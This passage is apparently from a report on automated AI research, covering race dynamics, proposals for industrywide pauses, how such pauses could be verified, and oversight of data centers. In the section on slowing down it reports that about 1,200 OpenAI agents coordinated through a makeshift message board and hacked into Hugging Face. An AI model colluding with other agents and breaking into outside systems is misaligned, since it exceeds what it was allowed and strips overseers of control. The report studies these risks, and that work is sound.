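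Companies don't know which case they are in, but they are acting as if speed matters. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that greatly accelerating AI research may be the wrong thing for the research community as a whole to do. Pistillo and colleagues quote companies that expect an early advantage in AI that builds AI to last. A company that believes this has a reason to remove human steps even if it would prefer that everyone kept them.

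Some limits come from outside the industry. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends on building more data centers, this opposition slows human-led and automated companies alike.

### Proposals for slowing down together

OpenAI slowed some of its work in the summer of 2026 after about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened its controls. In August it restricted its strongest models, the Astra class, to more secure computers. The following week, the number of chips assigned to those models fell by 59 percent, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting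 about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI concludes that compute tends to move to other uses when new controls are introduced. A slowdown that covers only certain models may therefore redirect research more than it reduces it.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause, which is stronger than Anthropic's conditional statement. Favaro and Clark write that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads, and that a slowdown that let the least careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. An agreement would have to include several well-funded companies in more than one country and specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

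Verification is the hardest part. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs have many other uses. A developer that secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. Favaro and Clark point out that countries have learned to verify arms agreements, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but that the methods and trust took decades to build.

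*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rejects a global pause as a bad idea that helps people with exaggerated fears and puts innovation at risk. Many other proposals stop short of a general pause. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Ord lists limits on monthly capability gains and pauses at set levels of ability.

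Chan and colleagues suggest similar limits. They also suggest closer oversight of data centers that run automated research, and testing new systems on networks cut off from the internet. They want governments to prepare these measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. They also warn that a badly designed law could let a government hold back every company except the one it favored.
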